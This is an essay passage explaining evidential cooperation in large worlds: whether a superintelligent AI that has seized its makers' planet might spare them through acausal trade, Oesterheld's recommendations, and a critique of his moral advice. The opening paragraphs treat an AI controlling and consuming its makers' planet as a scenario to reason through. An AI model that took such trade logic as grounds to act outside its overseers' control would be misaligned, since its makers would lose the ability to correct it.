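An optimist can point out that a planet is a tiny part of what a superintelligence might eventually control, so a protector could save a great many civilizations while giving up very little. A pessimist can reply that protectors may be extremely rare, or that an AI that spares the planet loses more than the metal in it. At first, the planet may be all the AI has. If leaving it intact delays the AI's expansion, some distant galaxies will move out of reach, and the loss could be much larger than one planet.

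Even if the AI would spare a planet in exchange for few resources, protectors may prefer to use those resources differently. A protector that wants as many happy lives as possible might be able to create more of them with the same resources than would exist on the spared planet, in which case it would have no reason to trade for a rescue. The deal needs protectors who particularly want existing civilizations to survive, and who offer the AI at least as much as anyone else would offer it to use the planet for another purpose.

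The AI must also be willing to make acausal trades, and one that follows causal decision theory would take the planet. A willing AI might still do only what the deal required, such as keeping a few people alive in a small habitat or storing everyone as data. The protectors would therefore have to decide exactly what they wanted in return, and the AI would have to infer these terms without hearing from them.

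Members of the threatened species might hope to save themselves by resolving to reward AIs that spare others, if they ever control a superintelligence. The resolution helps only if those who succeed keep it. By then they are safe and have no selfish reason to do so, so they will keep it only if they are altruistic or updateless. If only one civilization in a million succeeds, it has to reward the AIs that spare all the others, and the resolution may be hardest to keep when the most lives depend on it.

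Correlated decisions could also lead a strong agent to spare a weak one, as in the earlier case of the civilization that didn't know its own rank. An AI certain that nothing could ever threaten it lacks this motive. It may still have reason to serve other cooperators' values, but it would then spare its makers only if they were cooperators themselves or if enough cooperators elsewhere cared about them. None of this gives a species good reason to be less careful about the AI it builds, because a rescue requires all these conditions to hold and the species can't check any of them beforehand.

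### What proponents recommend

Oesterheld considers it perhaps most important to ensure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. If ECL is sound, such an AI will discover it and work out the terms of cooperation better than humans could. If no other civilizations exist, it can stop spending resources on their values. He is more wary of directly giving an AI the estimated values of distant cooperators, because if ECL turned out to be mistaken, the AI would keep serving those values and gain nothing in return.

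The makers would still have to give their AI good values, because joining a compromise wouldn't reduce their influence. Suppose a thousand equally powerful civilizations each build an AI, and all the AIs join one compromise. Each civilization then determines a thousandth of a goal that a thousand AIs pursue, which gives it as much influence as having one AI to itself. In case the makers fail to give their AI the values they want, Oesterheld adopts Nick Bostrom's proposal to give it backup values that are easy for others to trade with. He also sees some merit in focusing on preventing the worst outcomes, because war, suffering and extinction are often unacceptable even under value systems with different ideal futures.

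He recommends that people who don't build AIs do further research and spread the idea. Someone who persuades two others to cooperate contributes more than they could by cooperating alone. He also recommends promoting ordinary cooperation on Earth. Suppose two rivals play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An outsider who cares about both rivals' values adds up their payoffs, which total 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. She therefore gains 1 for each rival she persuades to cooperate, whatever the other does.

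A rival who adopts this view also does better by cooperating in a single round. But in repeated dealings he shouldn't cooperate unconditionally, because the other side could then defect every time without losing anything. Oesterheld suggests punishing defection to some extent, but leaves the best strategy to future research.

ECL also discourages trying to pull society away from values that other cooperators hold. If you care more about suffering than most people do, and you campaign for everyone to give it more weight at the expense of knowledge or nature, that is evidence that people elsewhere who care less than average about suffering are campaigning in the opposite direction. Oesterheld makes an exception for civilizations whose values are far from the average among cooperators, because everyone may gain if they move towards that average.

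Oesterheld's advice on which morals to spread is less convincing. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Oesterheld recommends promoting care and fairness, because the other three usually attach to a particular nation, leader or faith. Haidt's research finds that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives value all five. The argument therefore favours the politics of the mostly liberal community in which it circulates. It may still be correct, but it deserves the suspicion that Oesterheld himself recommends for "superrationalizing", his term for when reasoning of this kind supports what someone already wanted to do.

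*Commenting on MSR, Part 2* uses the same word for believing that you follow one rule while following another. In its example, Straightforwardists hold values that popular projects already serve, and Complicatedists hold values that are hard to help. A Straightforwardist might reason that everyone should do whatever benefits the most value systems. This reasoning is convenient for Straightforwardists, but Complicatedists have no such reason to think so crudely, so a Straightforwardist's choice is poor evidence of what Complicatedists will do. Complicatedists make a similar mistake if they work on popular projects and trust others to handle the difficult cases, because they can hardly expect others to look for chances to help unusual values if even they don't.

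The draft therefore proposes a practical procedure. Cooperators would count only the value systems found on Earth, weighting each by the number and influence of its interested supporters. They would correct these weights for accidents of history and find out what each group wants by talking to its supporters. They would drop or adjust projects that harm other groups, then work on whatever they are best placed to do compared with other cooperators. To keep rare values from being forgotten, they could spend an hour each month on a randomly chosen value system and carry out any promising idea for helping it that takes few resources.

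According to the draft, considering only local values can still help the rest of the universe, because if you serve the values you know best, similar agents elsewhere will serve the values they know best, and some of them will know yours. You also don't gain by including as many value systems as possible, because each new one takes attention from the others. The proposal works only if your values exist alongside different ones in other civilizations. Someone whose values are unique to Earth would help their neighbours and get nothing back from elsewhere.

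Some of the largest gains from cooperation may come when value systems differ in how much they care about scale. Suppose Alice wants as many happy people as possible, while Bob wants a few galaxies run according to his traditions and has little use for more. Each has an even chance of gaining control of the same 100 galaxies. If they agree that Bob will get 10 whatever happens, Alice's expected share rises from 50 to 90, and Bob is certain to get what he most wants. But Bob may insist on half because he has half the power. They can make such a deal on Earth without believing in distant civilizations, and each can check that the other keeps to it.

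The draft's author presents its procedure as an exercise in working out what would follow if ECL were correct, and warns that many steps rely on intuition. Later research has turned towards AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL lists nine pieces from 2023, including Finnveden's *ECL with AI* and another on whether we can benefit the values of distant AIs. The Center, whose predecessor published Oesterheld's original paper, says ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.
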